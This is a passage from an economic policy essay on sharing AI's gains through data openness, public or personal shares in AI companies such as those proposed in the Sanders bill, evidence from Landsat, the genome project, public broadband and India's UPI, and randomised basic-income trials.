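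Restriction also makes more sense for material that dates quickly. A developer's old copy of a history book stays useful, but old news and programming advice soon go out of date, so their producers can charge for new material even if they can't recover what has already been copied. There is less reason to restrict data that people can use without much capital, and free Landsat satellite images and the public human genome are the usual examples of what openness can achieve. Some writers would leave the data open and share the profits instead. Capita's *The New Commons* (2025), for instance, argues for a cash dividend on the ground that AI wealth comes from a commons.

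Payments from private companies could keep Wikipedia's servers running, but money may not replace what volunteers do, such as writing the articles. Han and colleagues point out that volunteers have long contributed because they wanted to help people solve problems they couldn't solve alone, and suggest that this motive may fade as chatbots do more of the helping. Vincent and colleagues think some contributors will stop if they come to believe that their work mainly enriches private companies.

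## Public wealth funds and personal shares in AI

If communities can't easily charge AI developers for their data, the public could own part of the companies instead. A public AI service lets people use the technology, and a tax takes part of the owners' income every year. Shares, by contrast, gain value as soon as investors expect higher profits, even if a company has yet to earn any, and may give the public votes. A cash-flow tax can collect a similar share of the returns on new investment, but it carries no votes. A public wealth fund can hold the shares, or citizens can own them individually.

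### Who has a claim on AI

The usual justification is that AI companies built their products from other people's work. Vermont senator Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by his Senate office, that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge and the creative work of tens of millions of people. A summary of his bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, making a similar point. Public funding of research strengthens the claim. Canada, for instance, helped pay for Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks long before technology companies took much interest in it.

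In *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Leddy reports an objection from Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Training AI on text also doesn't use the text up, as burning oil does. People who write textbooks or design bridges use inherited knowledge too, without owing the government half the business. Much of the training text also came from abroad, but the bill would pay only Americans.

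These objections weaken the claim but don't defeat it. AI developers have used far more of the world's writing than any textbook author, and some of the people who wrote it may lose income as a result. But a tax could satisfy the claim as well as shares could, and the claim gives no reason to choose 50% over 5%. The better reasons for shares are practical. The public can acquire them early, and they offer some insurance if AI replaces workers.

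### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on companies that take in at least $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the free-market think tank American Action Forum, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones to the Treasury. An investor who owned 10% of the company would then own 5%. The tax would apply to every class of share, so a founder with 60% of the votes would drop to 30%.

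The threshold creates a cliff. Suppose a robotics company is worth $3 billion and has $199 million in sales. Another million dollars of sales would cost its owners about $1.5 billion in stock. They might stop growing the company or sell it to a larger one that already pays the tax. Either choice would protect the leading companies from a new competitor.

The Forum also reads the bill as covering any shares a company issues later, which would keep the government's stake at half. That would make it expensive to raise money by selling stock. Suppose a company sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre and must give the Treasury an equal number for nothing. Half of the data centre's value goes to the Treasury, and the new investors need shares worth the $10 billion they paid. The existing private owners therefore gain only if the data centre is worth more than $20 billion. If the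 company borrows the money instead, they gain if the data centre is worth more than the debt. The bill would give AI companies a strong reason to borrow, when investors already worry about how much these companies owe.

Seven commissioners would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would nominate them from a list that Congress provides, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. Five of the seats would be reserved for particular interests or expertise: labour, fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety. The commission would also choose people to sit on each company's board. These directors would have to pursue goals such as worker welfare and fair competition even when doing so reduces profits, and shareholders could not hold them liable for it. The commission would have exactly half the votes, so it could block a proposal but would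 need the support of some private shareholders to pass one.

The bill would spread wealth widely, but it would also give the commission's seven members considerable power over the AI industry, because the commission would own half of every large AI company, including direct competitors. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate how these companies compete, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the commission's representatives have the same goals. The Forum calls such common ownership generally illegal, which overstates the law, since index funds own stakes in most of America's competing companies. However, an index fund doesn't own half of each company or send directors to every board, as the commission would.

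Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from AI. Leddy reports that the two parts could not share directors, own each other's stock or lend each other money. Google could no longer fund its AI models with profits from search advertising. This would weaken one of the big companies' advantages over specialised laboratories, but it would also end the kind of funding that let Meta give its Llama models away. Google's search engine already relies on its AI, so 90 days would be very little time to divide the company.

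The bill is unlikely to pass. It had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, according to *Make AI work for ordinary people* (Munis, 2026). In August the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warned that the bill could face constitutional challenges (IANS, 2026). The obvious challenge is that the US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property. Judges would have to decide whether a levy of half a company's stock is a tax or a taking.

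### Smaller stakes

OpenAI had suggested a public wealth fund two months earlier, in an April 2026 paper. The company's page about the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls it "intentionally early and exploratory". The fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. It would invest in companies that build or use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The hardest question is where the initial money would come from, and the paper says only that policymakers and AI companies should work that out together. Futurism objected that such a fund would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts, though diversified investments would reduce that risk.

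According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, the Financial Times reported in July that Altman had floated the idea of leading AI companies each giving 5% of their equity to the US government. He had already told Sanders that he supported public equity but not a 50% stake. The Fulcrum describes the "Altman plan" as an $800 billion trust that the Treasury would sell off over ten years. The Financial Express reports that Anthropic said it was exploring a "digital dividend", a payment that would be funded by taxes on the AI sector rather than by returns on shares.

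In June, President Trump described a possible "partnership with the American public", according to the Los Angeles Times article *On public ownership in AI, Trump and Bernie Sanders find common ground*. His officials disagreed about its form. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put AI shares into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts that a 2025 law created for American children.

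The administration has since bought more shares without creating a public fund. By October 2026 it had announced 43 deals for shares or rights to buy them, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The largest was for a 9.9% stake in the chip maker Intel, which the government bought for $8.9 billion in August 2025. The stake's value rose to as much as $61 billion, then fell to about $41 billion. In November Trump said he had thought about a stake in Nvidia and that it was "probably not too late". By early December he was reportedly considering the purchase but had also raised doubts about whether it would be legal, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Congress has not approved this portfolio, as DeHaven notes, so citizens have no legal right to its returns.

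Canada is buying a stake in a single AI developer, Cohere of Toronto. The government will invest up to C$1.6 billion in stages, and Cohere will report regularly on jobs and investment in Canada, according to BetaKit. The funding round valued Cohere at more than $20 billion, so the full investment would buy less than 6% of it. A stake that size gives the government little influence unless the contract grants it special rights, though Evan Solomon, the AI minister, says it gives Canadians "a seat at the table".

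Canada's government has cited Cohere as the kind of company its planned Canada Strong Fund could invest in. Bloomberg reports that the fund will start with C$25 billion of public money, or about C$600 per Canadian. It will invest only in Canada, and in energy projects and airports as well as technology, so it is more an industrial policy than a way to share AI profits.

### What the shares would pay

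The Sanders fund would pay out 5% of its value each year. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion, so the payout would be $350 billion, or $1,029 for each of about 340 million Americans. The table applies the same 5% rate to the smaller stakes. For OpenAI, it uses investors' March 2026 valuation of $852 billion.

| Public holding | Value | Yearly payout at 5% | Per American |
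|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the largest AI companies | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |
| The same shares after prices halve | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $515 |
| The Altman plan, as The Fulcrum describes it | $800 billion | $40 billion | $118 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |
| The US stake in Intel, October 2026 | $41 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |

If the Treasury sold the $800 billion of shares over ten years, it could pay each person about $235 a year, plus any growth in the shares' value, after which the payments would end.

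The $1,029 figure assumes that the whole payout goes into cheques. But the bill's summary also promises to use the money for health care, education and housing, which would make the cheques smaller. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect, so the $350 billion payout would replace only about 3% of their wages.

Many AI companies also pay no dividends. When a reporter asked Sanders what would happen if they kept making no profit, he answered, "We will see what happens," and added that Americans would lose nothing because they would get the stock for free. His bill bases the payout on the fund's market value, so the fund could still pay by selling shares. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell $350 billion of stock in the first year, nearly four times the $91 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public in November 2026. Selling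 that much would probably push prices down.

Selling shares would also reduce the public's control. If the fund sold 5% of its shares each year and received no new ones, its stake would fall from 50% to 47.5% after one year and to about 30% after ten. The remaining shares would still be worth $7 trillion if their price rose by about 5.3% a year, so people could keep receiving the same cheque while the commission lost its power to block decisions.

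### Norway and Alaska

Norway established its fund in 1990 to invest the state's oil revenue. The fund was worth over $2.3 trillion in October 2026 and owned about 1.5% of the shares of the world's listed companies, according to CFi.CN's *全球最大主权财富基金三季度亏损近300亿美元，继续对大型科技股保持谨慎* (2026). It invests only abroad, and its managers must keep its investments close to a global index that the finance ministry chooses. About a quarter of the money is in bonds.

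Norway's government is supposed to spend only the expected real return on its wealth fund, now about 3% a year. On $2.3 trillion, that is $69 billion a year, or roughly $12,000 per Norwegian. The money goes into the state budget, not to individuals. To match the fund's $410,000 per person, the United States would need about $140 trillion, far more than its stock market is worth.

Alaska's fund is much smaller, but it pays people directly. The state amended its constitution in 1976 to save at least a quarter of its mineral royalties, and almost every resident has received a yearly dividend since 1982. The fund has over $89 billion, according to the summary of the Sanders bill, and paid each recipient $1,000 in 2025.

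The dividend does not seem to have made Alaskans stop working. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared the state with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had moved in the same way before 1982. Overall employment was no lower in Alaska than in the comparison group, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. One explanation is that people spent their dividends locally and businesses hired more staff, which made up for anyone who chose to work less. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska Anchorage estimated in 2016 that the dividend kept roughly 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans out of poverty each year. These are good results, but a payment of one or two thousand dollars is too little to live on, so they don't show how people would respond to a dividend large enough to replace a wage.

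Alaska's politicians have cut the dividend several times. In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for it, so each person received $1,022 instead of more than $2,000. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend needs a yearly appropriation like any other spending. A 2018 law allowed the legislature to draw a set percentage of the fund's average value over several years, without reserving any part for dividends. At the fund's current size, a 5% draw would come to about $6,000 per resident. Most of the draw now pays for public services. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as in 1982, although prices have more than tripled since.

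Alaska cut the dividend even though nearly everyone in the state receives it, which counts against the view that a benefit is safe once enough people depend on it. The constitution stopped politicians from spending the fund's principal, but the payment had no comparable protection. The cuts helped Alaska avoid bringing back an income tax. But a cut of $1,000 a person takes as much from a poor family as from a rich one of the same size, whereas an income tax would have taken more from the rich.

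### Why AI shares are riskier than oil money

Oil income is volatile too, but Norway receives it as cash and buys other assets, so a fall in the oil price reduces new deposits without wiping out the old ones. The Sanders fund would keep its money in AI, the industry it came from. The Hoover Institution adds that AI's value depends on continued innovation by private firms. Unlike an oil field, an AI firm could move abroad or lose its best engineers if the government took a larger share.

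The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026. AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) attributes the fall partly to rising borrowing costs and partly to election results that made restrictions on data centres more likely. By 20 November the index was 18% below its record of 6 October, according to CNN's *Wall Street sell-off wipes out Nasdaq’s gains for the year*. An AFP analysis in The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) found that the seven largest technology companies lost more than $4 trillion in value over about six weeks.

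Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% over the same period, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, suddenly resigned. They rose 31% when the board brought him back, but ended November about 36% below their October peak, according to UA.News' *Fundusze emerytalne mają do 706,6 mld dolarów w akcjach AI*. If all the fund's shares had moved in line with Nvidia's, the $1,029 payment would have dropped to about $540 at the low point and recovered to about $660 by the end of the month.

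A fund can smooth its payments by averaging its value over several years, as Alaska's does. If the fund halved in value after four steady years, a payment based on a five-year average would fall by only 10%, to $926. But the fund would be paying out 9% of what it had left. If prices did not recover, the payment would keep falling until it reached half its original amount.

Diversification works better. The Equable Institute, a research group, calculated that American state and local pension funds had between 9% and 11% of their money in AI-related stocks in June 2026. If those stocks halved in value and nothing else changed, a fund with 10% of its assets in them would lose 5%. The pension funds' AI-related holdings were worth between $578 billion and $707 billion, so public bodies already own AI shares on nearly the scale of the Altman plan. However, the main beneficiaries are public employees,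 and taxpayers may have to cover the losses because the pensions are promised in advance.

Volatility would matter less if AI shares reliably rose when workers lost out, which is the insurance Korinek and Lockwood have in mind. In November, though, AI shares fell because of expensive loans, an election and trouble at one company, none of which made anyone's job safer. In an ordinary recession, people could lose their wages and part of their dividend at the same time. The insurance may still work over decades, since it's hard to imagine AI doing most of the world's work while the whole industry stays worthless. But the profits might go to companies that use AI or to developers that don't exist yet, which a broad fund is more likely to own.

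### Shares in people's own names

If the government divided the Sanders fund's $7 trillion equally, each American would own about $20,600 of stock. A legislature could not redirect the income as easily as Alaska's did, but some people would sell early, as many Russians did with their vouchers. Bessent's plan for Trump Accounts would delay such sales, because children generally can't withdraw the money until they turn 18, but it would not help an adult who loses a job next year.

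The Canada Strong Fund will offer another kind of personal share. The government plans to sell notes to the public in early 2027. These would pay more if the fund does well, up to a limit, and return the original investment if it does badly. A saver who puts in C$1,000 would get at least C$1,000 back even if the fund lost half its value, because taxpayers would make up the difference. People with no savings couldn't buy notes but would still share the cost of the guarantee.

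Altman also suggested a "universal basic compute" on the *All-In* podcast in May 2024. Everyone would get a share of the computing capacity of GPT-7, then a hypothetical future model. They could use their share, resell it or donate it to a cause such as cancer research.

A share of one data centre would not be worth much. Colossus 2 has enough power for about 675,000 H100 chips. If all of them ran all year, each American's share would be about 17 chip-hours, worth $35 at $2 an hour. The data centre would have to be about 30 times larger to match the Sanders payment. Unlike a user of a free chatbot, the owner of a computing allowance could profit from a shortage. If the price of chip time doubled, the allowance would be worth $70. But somebody would have to keep replacing the chips as they aged. And if most people sold their hours to the same few companies, the income would be widely shared,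 but those companies would still decide what to build.

### Income and control

The holdings in the table could begin with the same market value and still have very different effects.

| Holding | Income | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting AI shares | Follows the fortunes of AI companies | Stays with founders and other private owners |
| Voting AI shares | The same, less whatever public goals cost the companies | A public body can block decisions if it has enough votes |
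| Small stakes in thousands of companies | Steadier, and includes the gains of companies that use AI | Very little in any one company |
| AI shares in citizens' own names | Follows AI companies until the owner sells | Scattered, unless the owners appoint someone to vote for them |

Voting rights don't always give a shareholder much control. The US government owns voting shares in Intel, but a 2025 agreement requires it to vote with the board on most questions. Law professor Jeremy Bearer-Friend and a colleague have proposed a tax payable in stock that also wouldn't give the government control. Either arrangement could reduce the concentration of wealth while leaving the same executives in charge.

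A fund that did use its votes would sometimes have to give up income. If the commission delayed a risky model and the companies lost 10% of their value, each person's cheque would shrink by about $100. Many citizens might accept that for safety, but a government that had come to depend on the money might not, a danger Sanders and Schneier also see in public ownership.

A government can use separate holdings for income and control. Norway's fund has small stakes in thousands of foreign companies, while the state directly owns two-thirds of Equinor, the country's main oil company. The US government has a "golden share" in US Steel, which gives it a veto over certain decisions but no claim on the profits. An AI policy could combine a diversified fund with a golden share in each leading AI lab, which would let the government veto a few decisions, such as releasing a dangerous model or moving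 the AI business into another company. That would cost shareholders far less than giving up half their stock, and the fund could sell AI shares to pay its dividend without the government losing its veto.

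## Natural experiments with public resources in other industries

A public wealth fund shares out AI companies' profits, while public computing, models and data are meant to change who can compete for them. So far nobody has measured well whether any AI programme has this effect. NAIRR, for example, can count the research teams it serves but can't measure what they would have done without it.

Older public resources offer better evidence because some produced natural experiments. In a natural experiment, an accident, a rule or a deadline gives some people or places a resource before others, and researchers compare the two groups almost as if they had assigned them at random. The comparison of Alaska, which pays its residents a dividend, with similar states follows this logic. Satellite images and gene sequences provide good natural experiments. The evidence on public broadband relies more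 on economic models, and India's payment network has no comparison group because it opened to the whole country at once.

### Satellite images and gold

NASA launched the first Landsat satellite in 1972, mainly for farming. A government centre in South Dakota sold the images to anyone for about $10 to $50 each. Geologists soon noticed long faults in the Earth's crust on the images that nobody had spotted from the ground. Gold often occurs along such faults.

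NASA wanted to photograph all the world's land, but the satellites' tape recorders wore out and clouds spoiled many images. Some places therefore got their first usable image years after others, for reasons that had nothing to do with gold. Nagaraj (2015), in *The Private Impact of Public Maps*, divided the land into 9,493 blocks, each 185 kilometres square, and located 740 significant gold discoveries made between 1950 and 1990. He compared the change in discoveries after a block got its image with the change over the same years in blocks that did not yet have one. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Like the Stack Overflow comparison, it removes the effects of events that touch every place at once, and it also removes the effects of permanent differences between places, such as richer rock.

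Having a usable image added about 16 discoveries a year per 10,000 blocks. The average over the whole period was 19, so Nagaraj describes the effect as almost a doubling. It took about seven years to appear. A second method, based only on each region's normal cloudiness, gave an effect more than six times as large. The doubling is the safer figure because, as Nagaraj concedes, cloudiness may be a flawed proxy for the timing of the images.

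Before Landsat, small exploration firms made about 0.8 discoveries a year per 10,000 blocks, and large firms (including state-owned ones) made about 6.9. Landsat added about 4 a year for small firms and 12 for large ones. Small firms' share was therefore a tenth of all discoveries before Landsat and a quarter of the additional ones, and Nagaraj (2022) reports the same change in the published version of the study. But large firms' lead grew in absolute terms, much as Vincent and colleagues would expect when users with more capital get the same open information.

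Small firms gained proportionally more because the images replaced aerial surveys, which only large companies could afford. Small firms had relied on public information and their founders' knowledge. They could also afford the next step, early exploration, which cost about $2 million a year for each project. Building a mine can cost more than $1.5 billion, but a small firm can sell its deposit to a mining company instead. Cheap images therefore made it easier to compete in finding gold, but not in mining it.

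A firm needs a secure claim to a deposit before it can sell it. In the third of regions that mining executives rated best for property rights, clear regulation and similar conditions, small firms' rate of discovery rose by about 15 times its earlier level, compared with 6.6 times for large firms. In the worst-rated third, large firms gained a little and small firms found fewer deposits than before. But the ratings come from a 2014 survey, and some regions may have adopted good mining laws because people had found gold there.

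Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, found that scientists produced more and better research with Landsat images after the US government cut the price and relaxed the limits on sharing in the mid-1990s.

### Genes that one company held for two years

The Human Genome Project, a public effort to read all human genes, began in 1990 and from 1996 put each new sequence online within a day. Celera, a private company, began its own sequencing in 1999 and published an incomplete draft in 2001. Celera set the terms for using the genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research, but drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for the database, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on one of these genes had to negotiate a licence with Celera. By 2003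 the public project had sequenced all of these genes too, which made them free to use.

In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2010) identified 1,682 of 27,882 genes as having been held by Celera. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers about each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 for public genes from the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the public ones.

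Part of this gap arose because public scientists had started with genes of known medical importance, such as the one linked to Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were less promising on average. Williams therefore also followed the same genes before and after they became free, and compared Celera genes freed in 2002 with those freed in 2003, which had attracted similar attention beforehand. She estimates the overall loss of later research and products at 20% to 30%. Scientists' knowledge of how the genes freed in 2003 were linked to disease seemed to stay about a year behind.

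Licensing can discourage research even when both sides would gain from a deal. If a company develops a test before negotiating a license, it has already spent its money, and the gene's owner can demand most of the profit. Negotiating first would avoid this, but Williams cites evidence that chemical and pharmaceutical companies reach only 23% of their licensing agreements that early. Once a gene was free to use, laboratories faced few other obstacles and could turn a confirmed finding into a working test within weeks or months.

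The study measures how much research people did, not which companies gained. A $5 million fee would burden a start-up more than Pfizer, so openness may have helped newcomers most, but Williams did not test this. She also does not conclude that the world would have been better off without Celera. After the company announced its plans, the public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credited Celera. Williams suggests that paying Celera a lump sum to release the genes immediately might have kept that benefit without delaying later research.

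### Public broadband and private competitors

Most American households can choose between only a few internet providers, because each company has to lay its own cables. Some towns have built their own fibre networks to compete with them. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compared prices in 27 places with such networks, and the community network was the cheapest in 23 of them, according to POTs and PANs' *The Value of Broadband Competition*. There, its cheapest service cost 2.9% to 50% less than the best private offer (IP Carrier, 2018). In the other four, a private company was cheaper by 6.9% to 30.5%.

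These figures show that public networks are often cheap, but they do not show that private companies cut their prices in response. Whether private companies raise their speeds is also disputed. Cities that own their electricity supplier can start a broadband network more easily than others, and private cable and telephone companies have tended to offer lower top speeds in those cities. This difference disappears in states that restrict public networks, which suggests that the prospect of public competition discourages private investment rather than encouraging it.

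Wilson (2025), in *Does Public Competition Crowd Out Private Investment?*, estimated what households would pay for broadband and modelled how companies and cities decide where to build. In his simulation, banning public networks would cost consumers and cities $27 billion over ten years and raise private companies' profits by $23 billion. Public networks would therefore add about $4 billion in total, but they would mainly move money from private companies to consumers and cities. Anyone worried about economic concentration would consider that transfer a substantial benefit in itself.

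Wilson also found that public networks displace more private fibre than they prompt companies to build. He had said the reverse in an earlier interview in Pomona College's *Q&A*, that for every public network, the threat of one led private companies to make 1.7 upgrades they would not otherwise have made. Because his estimates changed direction, it would be unwise to base a policy on either.

Zou (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion in *Dynamic Competition in Networked Markets*. In the Boston area between 2015 and 2019, the arrival of any new provider was associated with prices only $1.29 lower but speeds 77.6 megabits per second higher. Zou then simulated a city-owned fibre network there. In the simulation, fibre became available to 10% more households, but the dominant cable company cut its spending on upgrades by 10% and its speeds by 11%. Consumers as a whole were worse off, and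 low-income households lost the most.

Zou got better results by requiring existing companies to lease their lines to competitors. With fees like those in Britain, consumers' gains from broadband grew by 12% and the new companies' profits by 58%, at the expense of the established ones. When she reduced the one-time connection fee from $120 to $15 and raised the leasing fee from $100 to $160, consumers gained 14% and every company earned more than before. A low connection fee makes it easier for new companies to enter the market, and the higher leasing fee gives the lines' owner a reason to keep investing.

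The towns have often struggled to pay for their networks. Yoo, Lambert and Pfenninger's *Municipal Fiber in the United States* examined 15 projects that operated from 2010 to 2019. None brought in enough cash in the short run to stay solvent without outside money or debt relief. Inside Towers' *Municipal Fiber Networks Are a Tough Sell* explains that income from subscribers mattered more than building and running the network efficiently. Provo, Utah, borrowed about $39 million for a network and sold it to Google for $1 in 2013, while residents kept paying the debt.

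A public network's accounts leave out some of its benefits to the town, including any savings for customers of rival companies and any new businesses it attracts. According to Wilson, several companies credited Chattanooga's public network with their decision to move to the city or expand there. Someone still has to repay the loan, however, and a town that builds where a private company was about to build anyway takes on debt for little benefit.

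### India's free payment network

The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) lets people in India send money between bank accounts by phone. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which operates under the central bank, runs the network, and approved companies build the apps. Merchants have paid no fee since January 2020. UPI handles more than 23 billion payments a month, almost 86% of India's digital transactions, according to Outlook Business' *PhonePe, Google Pay Combined UPI Market Share Drops Below 80%* (2026).

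India's payment network, UPI, was open, but two private apps built on it, Google Pay and the Walmart-backed PhonePe, handled 80% of its payments in 2021 and 86% in May 2024. This doesn't prove that UPI caused the concentration. Without it, India might have ended up with a few closed payment companies that charged for every transaction.

The zero fee probably favoured companies with money from elsewhere. An app that earns nothing from payments still has to attract customers, often with cash rewards, and Google and Walmart could afford to wait for a return. CIOL's *NPCI May Delay UPI Market Share Cap Amid MDR Uncertainty* (2026) similarly reports that smaller apps find it hard to keep investing without income from transactions. But an early lead seems hard to overcome even for very rich competitors. Amazon and Meta also have payment apps on UPI, and they and smaller rivals planned to complain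 to NPCI about how the leading apps sign up users, use their contact data and control features such as automatic payments, according to Eastern Eye's *Amazon and Meta challenge PhonePe and Google Pay's 80 per cent hold*.

In November 2020 NPCI announced that no app could handle more than 30% of UPI payments. It gave existing apps until the end of 2022 to comply, then extended the deadline twice, by two years each time. By early December 2026 it had still not decided whether to enforce the cap on 31 December. A person with knowledge of the matter told Business Standard that another extension was likely (*MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share*, 2026).

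The cap would work slowly even if NPCI finally enforced it, because an app above the limit has to stop signing up new users but can keep its existing ones. In October 2026 PhonePe had 45.1% of payments and Google Pay 31.9%. If payments through these two apps stayed at their October level, all the other apps together would have to more than triple their payments before PhonePe's share fell to 30%.

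PhonePe's chief executive, Sameer Nigam, argues that his company isn't keeping anyone out, because 600 million more Indians have yet to join UPI and any app can compete for them. Some evidence supports him. The two leaders' combined share fell from 85.1% to 77% in the two years to October 2026, with no cap on market share in force, and two apps launched in the previous two years, Navi and super.money, had won 5.5% between them by May. NPCI's own app, BHIM, had only 1% of payments after two years of investment and fivefold growth, which gives little reason to expect a public app to take customers from popular private ones.

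Charging merchants may not help newcomers much either. NPCI planned to introduce a 0.4% fee on most merchant payments above ₹2,000 (about $21) from 15 October 2026, but postponed it two days before. The fee would give small apps some income, but Khaleej Times' *Big to get bigger* (2026) cites an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that PhonePe and Google Pay would collect about $900 million of a possible $1.1 billion a year.

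Payments have nevertheless remained free for Indians, because NPCI, the public body, sets the fee merchants pay. The two apps have so far earned little from payments themselves, despite their large market share. They may earn more from what they learn about their users, for example by offering them loans, and NPCI's control of the fee does not limit that.

### How far these cases apply to AI

The table matches each resource with the part of AI it most resembles.

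| Resource | What a newcomer still needed | Closest AI equivalent | Main difference in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | About $2 million a year to explore a site | Open weights for firms that build specialised products | Models go out of date within months |
| Gene sequences | A laboratory and a short time to develop a test | Weights and training data for researchers | Developers already sell access to closed models at posted prices |
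| Public broadband | Enough subscribers to repay the debt | A public AI service | Chips need replacing much sooner than cables |
| UPI | Users, and money to attract them | Free models underneath commercial apps | An assistant that remembers its user is harder to leave |

A two-person company that adapts an open-weight model to summarise hospital records is much like a small exploration firm. It gets the expensive input, the trained model, for free and can rent chips by the hour. A company that wants to train the next frontier model is more like one that has to build the mine, because free weights and data don't cover the cost of computing on that scale.

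Small AI companies may also find it harder than gold explorers do to keep what they gain. The finder of a gold deposit can claim it, and nobody can dig up the same gold elsewhere. If a small company's hospital product sells well, a larger company can copy the idea and perhaps build it on a better model. Openness could then produce many new companies that don't compete with the big ones for long.

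Another problem with the comparison is that Landsat took seven years to increase discoveries, and a public model would be obsolete long before then. In that time, AI companies might change the market in ways that a late public resource couldn't reverse.

The genome study gives a reason to care about shorter delays, such as the months by which open models trail closed ones. But a software firm that needs only a closed model's answers can buy them at a published price, without the licensing negotiations that Celera required. The delay probably does the most harm to researchers who need to examine or alter the model itself. To help them, a government could try the lump-sum idea by paying a developer to publish an older model that no longer earns much. That would probably cost far less than training an equivalent, although companies might start to withhold models they would otherwise have released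 for free.

Public broadband is most likely to help where one private company faces little competition and has no plans to improve its service. AI developers already compete hard in many uses, so a public model would add less competition there than a second broadband network does in a small town. If it took enough customers from private developers, they might also invest less, as the cable company did in Zou's simulation. Her leasing results suggest a different remedy for computing, in which cloud companies would have to rent chips to competitors on regulated terms. The continuing fee would have to cover the cost of replacing the chips and leave the owner a reason to buy more.

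UPI's experience applies most directly to open-weight models. Developers can build competing apps on the same free model, but most people may still use one or two apps that are familiar, come with the phone or have saved their earlier conversations. NPCI can limit what UPI apps charge for payments because every payment crosses its network. A government that publishes a model's weights can't limit what companies charge for using them in the same way.

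## Controlled trials of cash, capital and access to AI tools

In a randomised trial, researchers use a lottery to decide who receives a monthly income, a lump sum of capital or an AI adviser, rather than waiting for a natural experiment. The people who win the lottery differ from those who lose only by chance at the start, and researchers later compare the two groups. They can't do this with whole economies.

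Controlled trials can test part of Huang and Manning's claim that productive resources and the skills to use them make people participants, whereas payments make them dependents. The claim implies that capital or a useful tool should do more than a regular income to help people earn their own living, and trials can compare these effects. The claim also concerns citizens' power over their governments, which no trial has tested.

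### A thousand dollars a month in Texas and Illinois

The University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads extensive basic income study* reports that OpenAI provided, through the research organisation OpenResearch, $24 million of the almost $40 million that participants received in the most relevant American trial. The project grew out of Altman's belief that AI may make some form of basic income necessary. Research grants covered the design and analysis. Manning supported the study while he worked at OpenResearch.

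*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low or modest incomes. From November 2020, 1,000 of them received $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. The other 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40%. It totaled $12,000 a year, nearly twelve times what the Sanders fund would pay each American.

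In the revised results of January 2026, recipients earned about $1,800 a year less than the control group, not counting the payments. They worked one or two hours a week less, and their labour market participation was 4.1 percentage points lower. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. Household earnings fell by 28 cents for each dollar received. Recipients got $11,400 a year more in payments than the control group, so their households earned about $3,200 less and ended up about $8,200 better off.

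Vivalt and colleagues found little sign that cash let people hold out for a better job, retrain or start a business, as advocates of basic income often hope. Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. They stayed out of work for 0.8 months longer on average, but the researchers could rule out even small improvements in the quality of their jobs. Recipients were more interested in starting a business and more willing to take financial risks, but they didn't start noticeably more businesses. They also weren't significantly more likely to earn degrees, though the estimates were larger for younger people. They spent nearly all the money as it came, so most would have had few new assets to live on after the payments ended. They reported greater well-being in the first year, but not in the second or third.

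Recipients earned about 95% as much as the control group, so "dependents" is too strong a word for them. Someone who drops a Saturday shift because she can now afford to is a little less dependent on her employer. But few recipients became participants in Huang and Manning's sense either. The trial can't show whether capital would have worked better, because nobody received the whole $36,000 at once.

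The OpenResearch trial's results on work were also less favourable than those from Alaska's dividend, perhaps because extra spending across a whole state can create jobs. The trial's 1,000 recipients lived in 19 counties, including those around Dallas and Chicago, so their extra spending was far too small to create many jobs.

### Monthly payments and lump sums in Kenya

*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) compares income with capital directly. The charity GiveDirectly paid about 23,000 adults in 195 Kenyan villages. Two of the researchers are unpaid directors of the charity. In 44 villages, each adult was to receive $22.50 a month for 12 years. In 80 villages the same payments lasted two years, and in 71 each adult got $500 in two instalments, worth about as much as the two-year payments. Another 100 villages received nothing. GiveDirectly puts the extreme poverty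 line in Kenya at about $33 a month.

The researchers surveyed the villages after about two years, when all three groups had received similar amounts of money. The table compares each group with the villages that received none. Net revenue is business revenue minus costs, which exclude the family's own labour.

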